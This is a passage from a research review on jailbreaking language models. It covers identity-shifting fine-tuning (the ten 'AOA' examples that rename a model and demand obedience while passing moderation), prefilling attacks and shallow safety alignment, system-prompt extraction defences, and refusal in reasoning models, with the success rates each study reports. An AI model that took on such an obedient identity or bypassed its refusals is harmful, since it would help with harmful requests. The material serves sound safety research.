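In many such comparisons, the more skilled models also tend to differ in their safety training, so the effects of that training can be mistaken for effects of skill. *Code Red!* (2025) found that larger models gave fewer harmful answers to programming requests, but noted that organisations able to train very large models can also afford more safety work. In *Break the Breakout* (2024), Zephyr and Starling scored high for conversation and were highly vulnerable, but they lacked the safety training of the lower-scoring Llama-2-7b-chat. Anyone who looked only at the scores might mistakenly conclude that skill had made them vulnerable.

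Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, examined models with and without safety training. Without it, size had no consistent effect. In classifying film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but in filtering spam, some larger models did worse than much smaller ones. Among safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models, robustness rose steadily from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so the larger models did not look better just because they refused more plain requests. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each safety example. Their attacks added optimised strings of text rather than assigning a role.

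*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far different personas shifted models' answers to questions about morality. Within a model series, larger models' answers shifted slightly more, but the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The personas were ordinary characters, so even a clear trend would have shown only that larger models take on roles more fully, not that they comply with harmful requests.

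#### The same skill can help the defender

A model that follows instructions well can also follow the developer's. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Raccoon*, tried to make models reveal the confidential instructions of the applications they were running. They tested each model with and without a passage telling it to keep those instructions secret. The table gives the average success rate across 14 kinds of attack, using the best attack of each kind:

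| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 54% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 32% | 9% |
| Gemini Pro | 54% | 23% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 70% | 57% |

GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 until it was instructed to protect the text, when it became the most resistant model of all. This reversal fits the view that a skilled model more reliably carries out whichever instruction it treats as binding, so the ranking of instructions matters. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill simply makes a model easier to manipulate. A similar instruction would not necessarily stop an obedient role, because recognising every harmful request is a much broader task than keeping a text secret.

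Across recent models, general capability is only weakly related to resistance to jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with most of the leading AI companies, Davies reported that more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). He attributed the larger improvements to companies' targeted work on safeguards.

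Capability matters more once a jailbreak has succeeded. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and measured how much performance dropped on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Jailbreaking the stronger model therefore leaves the attacker with more of its abilities, even if that model is no easier to jailbreak.

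## Fine-tuning data that teach an obedient identity

A role prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model's safety training can still lead it to refuse. Qi and colleagues changed the weights by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat to adopt the obedient role. They took these two to represent the best closed and open models of 2023.

Qi and colleagues considered an attacker who is a customer of a fine-tuning service and controls the training examples but not the training procedure. The attacker wants the model to fulfil harmful requests of every kind, including kinds absent from the examples. The main obstacle is that the provider can inspect the examples and reject them, so Qi and colleagues tried to write ones that would pass inspection and still remove the model's refusals. This obstacle does not exist for Llama-2, whose weights are public.

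### What the ten examples contain

The researchers wrote the ten examples by hand. All ten share a system prompt with the usual parts of a role prompt: it cancels the model's old identity, names it AOA and requires it to obey.

In five of the examples, the user asks the character about itself, for instance whether it has principles that might lead it to refuse. The answers repeat the new name and promise to carry out instructions without evaluating them. The second and third answers are identical, as are the fourth and fifth.

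In the other five, the user asks for something harmless, such as an explanation of gravity, a joke about cats or instructions for cooking pasta. Every response opens with the same few sentences, in which the character agrees and restates its name, followed by a brief, ordinary answer.

The model is therefore never trained to fulfil a harmful request. Training only makes the obedient self-description and the agreeable opening more probable, so the model has to generalise beyond the examples to comply with harmful requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten examples, although the judge gave its worst score to all 100 of the openly harmful examples that the researchers used in another experiment.

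Qi and colleagues tested the trained models on the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. They kept the AOA system prompt and introduced each request with the same words used for the harmless tasks in training, so each test conversation looked almost exactly like a training example, except that the task was harmful.

### The results and the untrained control

The table gives the harmfulness rate for the AOA data and for the other kinds of data in the same paper:

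| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the AOA system prompt | 0% | 0% |
| 10 AOA examples, 3 epochs | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 AOA examples, 5 epochs | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 AOA examples, 10 epochs | 87.3% | 68.2% |
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 ordinary examples), 1 epoch | 31.8% | 16.1% |
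| Dolly (about 15,000 ordinary examples), 1 epoch | 23.9% | 12.1% |

The researchers trained Llama-2 in batches of ten, so each epoch was a single update of the weights, and after three updates it fulfilled more than half of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo had barely changed after three epochs but overtook Llama-2 by the tenth. OpenAI controlled the batch size and learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its slower start may reflect those settings rather than greater resistance. Llama-2 fulfilled 13 fewer of the 330 requests after ten epochs than after five, a difference too small to interpret.

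The first row of the table is the control. The AOA system prompt is itself a role prompt, but without fine-tuning, neither model fulfilled a single request under it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score was 1.00, which means that it always declined or changed the subject. It was safer under the AOA prompt than under the blander system prompts that came with the other datasets. Qi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model against this sort of role-play. The rise to 87.3% must come from the fine-tuning, because the prompt and the requests stayed the same.

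Because every test included the AOA prompt, the experiment doesn't show how the trained models would have behaved without it. They may have become obedient in general or learned to accept one role that they used to reject.

### Comparison with harmful and ordinary examples

With ten examples and five epochs, openly harmful examples were more effective than the AOA data on GPT-3.5 Turbo (88.8% against 49.1%). They were less effective on Llama-2 (50.0% against 72.1%), even though they show the model exactly the behaviour that the attacker wants. The harmful examples came with a system prompt telling the model always to carry out the user's instructions, so, like the AOA data, they taught obedience, as well as harmful content.

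Ordinary data had a smaller effect, even though there was far more of it. Alpaca contains machine-written requests and answers, while employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's. The researchers removed safety-related examples from both so that refusals in the data would not protect the model. More training on Alpaca did not raise the rate much further, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five. A higher learning rate and smaller batches raised the rate on Llama-2, but only to 46.4%. The loss of safety that comes with any fine-tuning therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole AOA effect, although the comparison is inexact because the runs also differed in batch size and number of updates.

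Qi and colleagues repeated the tests on AdvBench. After ten epochs on the AOA data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate was 86.9% and Llama-2's was 93.9%, about the same as after training on 100 openly harmful examples (85.0% and 95.6%). After training on Alpaca, the rates were 20.2% and 5.2%. Here, any response without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success, which is more lenient than counting only scores of 5. This may partly explain why Llama-2 looks so much worse on AdvBench than on HEx-PHI.

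The AOA training also reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers to varied tasks from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.62, about the level of Llama-2-13b-chat, a much smaller model. Training on 100 harmful examples lowered the score only to 7.46, while training on Alpaca lowered it to 6.68.

#### Dependence on the training method

The results above come from training all of the model's weights. Many people use cheaper methods that leave the original weights alone and train a small number of additional ones. Qi and colleagues tried three of these on Llama-2 and looked for good settings for each:

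| Method | AOA data | 100 openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| LoRA (small additions to the existing weight matrices) | 67.3% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-Adapter (a small trainable module) | 13.9% | 67.6% |
| Prefix tuning (learned vectors that precede the text) | 0% | 42.4% |

The effect of the AOA data depended much more on the training method than the effect of the harmful examples did. Ten harmless examples remove the refusals with some training methods but not others. One possible reason is that a model can learn to answer harmful requests directly from harmful examples, whereas the AOA data only work if the training also changes how the model responds to requests it has never seen.

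Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and noted that OpenAI might add safeguards that were not in place during their experiments. Later tests on OpenAI's models may therefore reflect defences designed against this attack.

### Later open models

Open models provide the cleaner evidence on whether the effect outlasted Llama-2, because no provider stands between the researcher and the model. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, trained three of them to present themselves as an absolutely obedient agent and to open each answer by agreeing. They then used a classifier built for the HarmBench test set to judge the answers:

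| | Before training | Obedient identity | 100 openly harmful examples | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 84.5% | 95.5% | 7.6% to 30.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 81.8% | 98.5% | 29.4% to 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 14.5% to 33.9% |

The ordinary tasks were writing database queries, solving mathematical word problems and summarising conversations. For all three models, harmful examples were the most damaging, the obedient identity was almost as damaging, and ordinary tasks were much less so.

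In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger version of the data. They took HelpSteer, a collection of mostly harmless requests and answers, and added the AOA system prompt before each request and the character's fixed opening before each answer. They did not include anything like the five conversations in which the character describes itself. After one epoch on 5,000 of these examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fulfilled 73% of the requests in HEx-PHI, up from 8.7% before training.

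A third test, in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026), used AOA data as a baseline for the paper's own method and gave lower figures. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the table above, the success rate was 23.67% after training all the weights and 64.00% with LoRA, compared with 11.33% before fine-tuning. LoRA had made little difference in the experiments on Llama-2, so its large advantage here probably depends on the settings.

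Reported success rates for an obedient identity on Llama-3.1-8B thus range from about 24% to 85%, on nearly the same list of requests. Part of the spread must come from how each team ran its tests, because the two teams also measured different rates for the untrained model (1.5% and 11.33%). Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and sampled five answers to each request. The teams also used different training examples and settings.

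The attack's success rate can also vary widely by chance from run to run. *LoX* (2025), a paper on making safety training more durable, reports three runs of the identity-shifting attack for each model it tested. One version of Mistral-7B without the added protection had success rates of 68%, 0% and 42%. Results for a version of Llama-2-7B were more consistent, at 85%, 78% and 90%. A single low result may therefore be due to chance, and a defence tested only once may look effective when the attack would have failed without it.

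### Later models behind a fine-tuning service

Results on OpenAI's newer models are much lower. Kazdan and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on about 1,000 examples for one epoch. According to their results table, the AOA version then fulfilled 1.3% of the requests in HEx-PHI, while the untrained model fulfilled 8.6%. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that the cost of fine-tuning kept them from testing other researchers' attacks on commercial models, which is hard to square with the table.)

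The researchers guess that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly than its standard ones. Another of their results supports this guess. GPT-4o also became safer when trained on unmodified HelpSteer data, with a rate of 4.3%, so the drop was not specific to the obedient identity. The AOA system prompt may also have made the obedient-identity model safer, if the researchers kept it in place during testing, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was safest under that prompt before fine-tuning. The safeguards were less effective against a different kind of training data, which the researchers designed to get around filters and which reached 57% on GPT-4o. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, also reports the 57% result.

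In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) made the widest comparison, fine-tuning ten models on the original ten examples in shuffled order. The order matters because shuffling had weakened the effect on Llama-2. They tested the models on AdvBench and instructed the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to distinguish answers that merely sound compliant from those that give usable detail.

| | AOA data, shuffled | Alpaca | Openly harmful data |
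|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 35.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 37.3% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 39.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9% | 41.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.2% | 36.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.5% | 42.3% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 39.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.2% | 38.1% | 98.5% |

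The AOA data did less damage than Alpaca on half of the models, including all four of the newer OpenAI ones. Qi and colleagues had found the reverse. The table doesn't include rates for the models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of an 11% or 16% rate was already there.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Xie and colleagues give the average for the AOA data as 28.94% in their text, but the ten rates in their table average 32.23%. They also report an average harm score of only 2.02 out of 5 for Llama-2. If an answer counts as a success when it scores above 3, the threshold they set for harmful training data, then a 50% success rate would require an average of at least 2.5. Errors of this size can't explain the broad difference between the older and newer OpenAI models, but the individual rates are not precise.

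GPT-4o had the lowest success rate in the AOA column but the second-highest average score, 3.15. If the same threshold applied, the answers that did not count as successes must have averaged at least 2.9, so most of them would have been half-compliant answers rather than refusals. The training may have changed GPT-4o's manner without getting it to provide much harmful content.

### Why the newer OpenAI models did better

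Xie and colleagues' table only partly supports their view that more capable models are harder to jailbreak by describing an obedient character. The small models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini resisted nearly as well as the large ones, and Qwen3-8B, though newer than GPT-4o, was about as vulnerable as Llama-2. Training can also matter a good deal among models of the same size. The DeepSeek model, a further-trained version of Llama-3-8B, complied half as often as Llama-3-8B itself.

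Provider safeguards could also explain the low AOA rates, but the evidence differs between the two studies. OpenAI's service rejected Kazdan and colleagues' openly harmful data, so a filter on the answers remains a plausible explanation in their study. Xie and colleagues report that they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on openly harmful data and reached success rates above 98%. If those figures are right, no filter was blocking harmful answers in their tests, and the low AOA rates there must have another cause, such as OpenAI's safety training or the shuffled examples.

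The data and the judges differ as well. Kazdan and colleagues used hundreds of ordinary tasks with the character's opening attached, and Xie and colleagues used the ten original conversations. One study used GPT-4o as the judge, and the other used GPT-4.1-mini and required usable detail. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model on the same examples with and without the provider's safeguards and have one judge score both versions. Only the provider can do that for a closed model.

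Yoon and colleagues tested the AOA data on GPT-4o and the three GPT-4.1 models. They describe it as substantially less effective than their own method, which reached between 54.80% and 81.73%. Published tests seem to stop with these models, the newest of which date from April 2025. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, so researchers have little time left to try the AOA data on its later models.

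## How control of the first words removes the refusal

The ten AOA conversations teach a model nothing about fraud or malware, so a model that helps with fraud afterwards must already have had the knowledge. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why so little training can get the model to use it. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If something makes the model open differently, little in its safety training stops it from giving a harmful answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

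### What a refusal opening does

When Qi and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-Chat the requests in HEx-PHI, it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". To see how much these openings matter, the researchers turned to the base models, which had no safety training, and used prefilling: they fixed the first words of each answer and let the model continue. The table gives the harmfulness rate for each opening:

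| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Prefilling the base models' replies with a five-word refusal made them almost as safe as the chat models, which scored 0% and 2.1% without any prefilling. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to comply, and a base model has learned that pattern. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its measurable effect just by making refusal openings likely.

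To check whether real safety training works this way, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model token by token. They took a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position they gave both models the request and the answer so far, and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

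Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the chat model gives to token *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the probability that the base model gives to it. The divergence is large when the chat model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the chat model gives them 98% and 2% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities later in the answer are 60% and 40% for one model and 55% and 45% for the other, the divergence is about 0.005.

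For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

### Why training settles on the opening

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering the probability of the first token can be enough to make a harmful answer rare. Suppose the first token of such an answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.8 once that token is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. If training lowers the first token's probability to 0.001 and doesn't change the probability of the rest, the whole answer's probability drops to 0.0008. But if someone supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.8.

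The usual training does little to correct this. In instruction tuning, the model imitates answers that people have written, and nobody naturally starts explaining how to commit a burglary and then declines. In preference training, the reward model scores answers that the chat model wrote itself. Once the chat model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what would come next.

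*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients, which determine how far each training example moves the weights. With the standard loss, the gradient that raises a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's current probability, so it is 0.95 for a token at 0.05 but only 0.1 for a token at 0.9. A base model gives the first words of a refusal a low probability, but after reading them it can predict much of the rest. Training on refusals therefore mostly changes the model's predictions for the opening words.

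Lyu and colleagues checked this on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful answers. Their proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1, but the measured averages were only around 0.5. That is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, but training could still raise these probabilities a good deal. The argument therefore explains why the training signal weakens after the opening better than why later tokens should stay almost untouched.

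### Prefilling as a test of depth

If safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, supplying those tokens for a harmful answer should bypass it. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which almost never gave harmful answers on its own. With 5 tokens supplied, the attack success rate was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase. Even with 40 tokens, more than four in ten answers did not get the judge's worst score. Safety training may therefore also affect later tokens, although an incompetent answer would also fail to get that score.

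The researchers then tested whether extending the safety training past the first few tokens made the model more robust. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway through such an answer and refuse. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The success rate of prefilling fell to 2.8% when the attacker supplied 5 tokens and to 4.5% with 40, and the model's divergence from the base model increased at later tokens.

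This retraining closely resembled the prefilling test, so a large improvement on that test is unsurprising. It is more informative that the retraining also had some benefit against two attacks that do not supply the opening directly. One adds a string of text, found by an automated search, that makes an affirmative opening more likely. Its success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The other samples many answers under different randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one. Its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

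### Why a few updates are enough

Qi and colleagues also measured the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat during fine-tuning on the 100 openly harmful examples from the original AOA study. The rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The loss was highest at the first few tokens of each answer, because safety training had made compliant openings unlikely. The gradients were also largest at these tokens, and after a few updates the model's predictions for them had changed most from the original. Fine-tuning therefore has its largest effect on the same few tokens that safety training had changed most.

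Ordinary data also produced large gradients at the first tokens, but for a different reason. Chat models assign very high probability to a friendly stock phrase at the start of an answer to a harmless request, whereas examples of database queries or summaries usually start straight with the content. After ten updates, the harmfulness rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% with the queries and 22.1% with the summaries. After more than 600, the rates were only 14.9% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large early corrections to the friendly opening also disturb the refusal opening.

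Fine-tuning on identity-shifting data changes the model's opening words much more directly, because the model can already do the harmless tasks and mostly has to learn the affirmation of obedience before them. When a harmful request arrives in the same format, the model writes the affirmation where the refusal would have been, then continues as its earlier training on text makes likely.

Qi and colleagues tested identity-shifting data with 100 examples, because the original ten did not fill their batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 79.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and to 83.6% on Gemma. A training loss that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's held the rate on Llama-2 to 8.1%, but only when combined with a gradual increase in the learning rate. The model with deeper safety training, which had learned to recover from a bad opening, still reached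 53.9%, so that training evidently gave only partial protection against further fine-tuning. The token-by-token measurements used harmful and ordinary data, so the evidence for the obedient identity is less direct.

### Separating the opening from the rest of the answer

Kazdan and colleagues measured the two parts of this process separately. Let *H* mean that the model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request, and *R* that the answer opens with a refusal. Every answer either opens with a refusal or does not, so:

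$$P(H) = P(H \mid R)\,P(R) + P(H \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)$$

The first term covers answers that open with a refusal and turn harmful anyway. The second covers harmful answers with any other opening.

They applied this to the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that they had trained on their enlarged AOA data. It opened with a refusal 17.3% of the time. To estimate how often each kind of opening led to harm, they forced the opening. A forced refusal led to a harmful answer 5% of the time, and a forced opening without a refusal 87.3% of the time. The overall rate should then be:

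$$0.05 \times 0.173 + 0.873 \times 0.827 \approx 0.009 + 0.722 = 0.73$$

The measured rate without forcing was also 73%. The next table gives the same calculation for the original model and for two other kinds of training data, one of which teaches a fixed agreeable opening but no new identity.

| | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a forced refusal | Harmful after another forced opening | Calculated total | Measured total |
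|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Obedient identity | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 73% |
| Agreeable opening only | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 56% |
| Openly harmful data | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 96% |

The obedient identity changed how often the model opened with a refusal and almost nothing else. Changing only the share of refusal openings, with the two conditional rates kept at the original model's values, still gives a calculated total of 72.6%, while changing only the conditional rates gives 12.7%. With openly harmful data, by contrast, the model often gave a harmful answer even after a forced refusal.

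The formula is exact only if the conditional rates describe answers that the model opened without forcing. Kazdan and colleagues measured these rates with forced openings, which can give different results. Without forcing, the original model probably skips the refusal mostly on milder requests, or opens with something vague that doesn't lead to a harmful answer. Forced openings apply to the worst requests as well. To match the measured 8.7%, about 58% of the answers that the original model opened without a refusal on its own would have to be harmful, compared with 87% under forcing.

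With 300 test requests, chance could explain some of the gap between 11.4% and 8.7%, but not the gap of nearly 20 percentage points for the agreeable opening. The close match for the obedient identity is therefore partly luck, and the calculation is better evidence of which quantity the training changed than of the exact rate that results.

A forced refusal also lowered the success rate of the identity-shifting data on two other models, from 49% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B and from 69% to 17% on Mistral-7B. Letting the original model write the first 15 tokens had a similar effect. The researchers added the forced refusals by hand to requests they knew to be harmful, so the experiment tested the mechanism but did not provide a usable safeguard.

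### How far this explains role prompts

Qi and colleagues did not test role prompts. Their closest evidence is the automated search for text that makes an affirmative opening more likely, which shows that a prompt alone can change the opening enough to produce harmful answers. Many role prompts ask for a label or set phrase at the start of each answer, which could have the same effect. Wei and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to open eagerly worked more often than telling it to open with a neutral greeting.

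Unlike prefilling, a role prompt does not supply the opening words, so the model must still write them and can refuse instead. The conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm explains why the model would begin in character, and shallow alignment helps explain why a harmful answer follows once it has. Claude v1.3 mostly did not begin in character under the role prompts of 2023, so any weakness after the opening made little difference in that case.

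Removing the refusal does not always produce a harmful answer. The persona that Zhang and colleagues tested on GPT-4o-mini removed nearly all refusals, yet the answers were mostly evasive or harmless. By contrast, most of the answers that Kazdan and colleagues forced were harmful. An opening that explicitly promises to carry out the request makes a harmful continuation much more likely than one that merely contains no refusal. This may be one reason AOA data, which train that promise into the weights, were much more effective on open models than most persona descriptions were on GPT-4o-mini.

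### Newer models

Prefilling still works on recent models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models with public weights and found all of them vulnerable. Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons before it answers, was clearly more resistant than most.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) cites the 2024 work and still describes current models as differing from their base models almost exclusively in the first few tokens. It also shows that training can produce a different pattern. The paper's model first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. The versions with and without safety training differ throughout the assessment, and they differ most near the decision.

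A model that continues a harmful answer may still carry information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looked for this information in the internal states of models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. The signal grew stronger as a harmful answer went on, and became easy to read when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The shallowness therefore lies in how the model uses this information to choose the next token, since the information is still available much deeper in the answer.

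#### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long passage of working, often called thinking, before the answer, which in principle lets them reconsider a bad start. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that the models seldom do. A simple classifier was trained on the internal state at the first thinking token of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word predicted refusal poorly, so the signal came from how the model had processed the request.

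After the first fifth of the thinking, the outcome rarely changed. Turning thinking off left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it did change, no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision can still be a good one, because many requests are easy to classify. But the thinking did little to correct wrong decisions.

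Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) give the reasoning a larger role in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five passages of reasoning and then five answers from each passage. In all four models they tested, answers from the same reasoning agreed with one another more than answers to the same prompt did in general, so the reasoning influenced whether the model refused.

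To find where in the reasoning the outcome (complying or refusing) was determined, they picked 32 prompts per model for which it depended heavily on the reasoning. In a small DeepSeek model trained on a larger model's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually.

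The two studies can be reconciled because Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues examined the minority on which the reasoning made the difference. Both found that their models commit to a direction early and mostly keep to it. In the small DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the reasoning seems to play the role that the first words of the answer play in an ordinary chat model.

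The point where the reasoning ends may be a second weak spot. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to track how strongly a model's internal states pointed towards refusal. In reasoning models with poor safety records, this refusal score fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no drop.

There is less evidence about the obedient identity in reasoning models. Xie and colleagues included Qwen3-8B and the small DeepSeek model in their tests of the AOA data, but we cannot tell from success rates alone whether the training changed the reasoning, the opening of the answer or both.

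## What changes inside a model after identity-shifting training

A fine-tuned model may write a scam letter because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and complies anyway. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examined the network's internals to tell these cases apart. It compared Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on the AOA data with the same model after training on openly harmful examples.

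### The three stages of a refusal

Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages. First the model recognises that a request is harmful and turns this into an internal signal to refuse. Then it opens the answer with a word such as "Sorry". Finally it completes the refusal, perhaps with a reason, without including any harmful content. They treat the opening as a separate stage because earlier jailbreaks had shown how much a refusal depends on it.

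The researchers trained the AOA version on the ten original conversations. For the other version, they took ten harmful requests from AdvBench, had a model without safety training answer them, and checked the answers by hand. After five epochs, the average score on HEx-PHI rose from close to 1 to about 4.5 for both versions, and about 75% of the answers got a 5. The researchers compared versions with similar scores so that any internal differences would not simply reflect how harmful each had become. They left the training system prompts out of the analysis after finding that this barely changed the scores.

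Their measurements all use the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it holds at each token position. In Llama-2-7B, each hidden state passes through 32 layers. Every layer adds the output of two components to it: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

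### Recognising a harmful request

Leong and colleagues used activation patching to find where the original model registers harm. This method copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. They wrote 55 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one that differed by only a few words, such as a question about making a pie instead of a bomb. They copied hidden states from the harmful run into the harmless one, one layer and position at a time, and measured how much each copy restored the lead of "Sorry" over "Sure" as the first word of the answer.

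The information began at the harmful words. Around layer 10 it moved to the start of the template text that follows the request, and around layer 14 it reached the last tokens before the answer. Later layers turned it into a signal to refuse.

The next step was to check whether fine-tuning had broken this chain. Here the researchers used probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can read some property from the hidden states. Their probe for each layer was the difference between two averages:

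$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token before the answer. If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, *d* would be (2, 0). The probe's output would then depend only on the first number, with a high value indicating harm.

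Leong and colleagues built the probes from the original model's hidden states and also applied them to the fine-tuned versions. From about layer 14 to the end, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests well in the original model. After AOA training, their accuracy followed almost the same curve across all layers. After training on openly harmful data, it was just as high in the middle layers but dropped sharply after about layer 19. The pattern was the same on 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that the researchers had not used to build the probes.

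A probe built on the original model still worked after training on the AOA data, so the model must still have encoded the information in much the same form. The drop in the probe's performance after harmful training is more ambiguous. The model may have lost the information, or it may have begun encoding it in a way the old probe could not detect. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model's hidden states could distinguish these possibilities.

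Leong and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training moved the hidden states. Training on openly harmful data moved them much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while training on the AOA data moved both by about the same amount. They conclude that AOA training shifts the hidden states at right angles to the direction that marks harm, but distances alone can't establish the angle. The probe results are better evidence that harmful and harmless requests remained separate in the hidden states.

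#### Harm and refusal as separate signals

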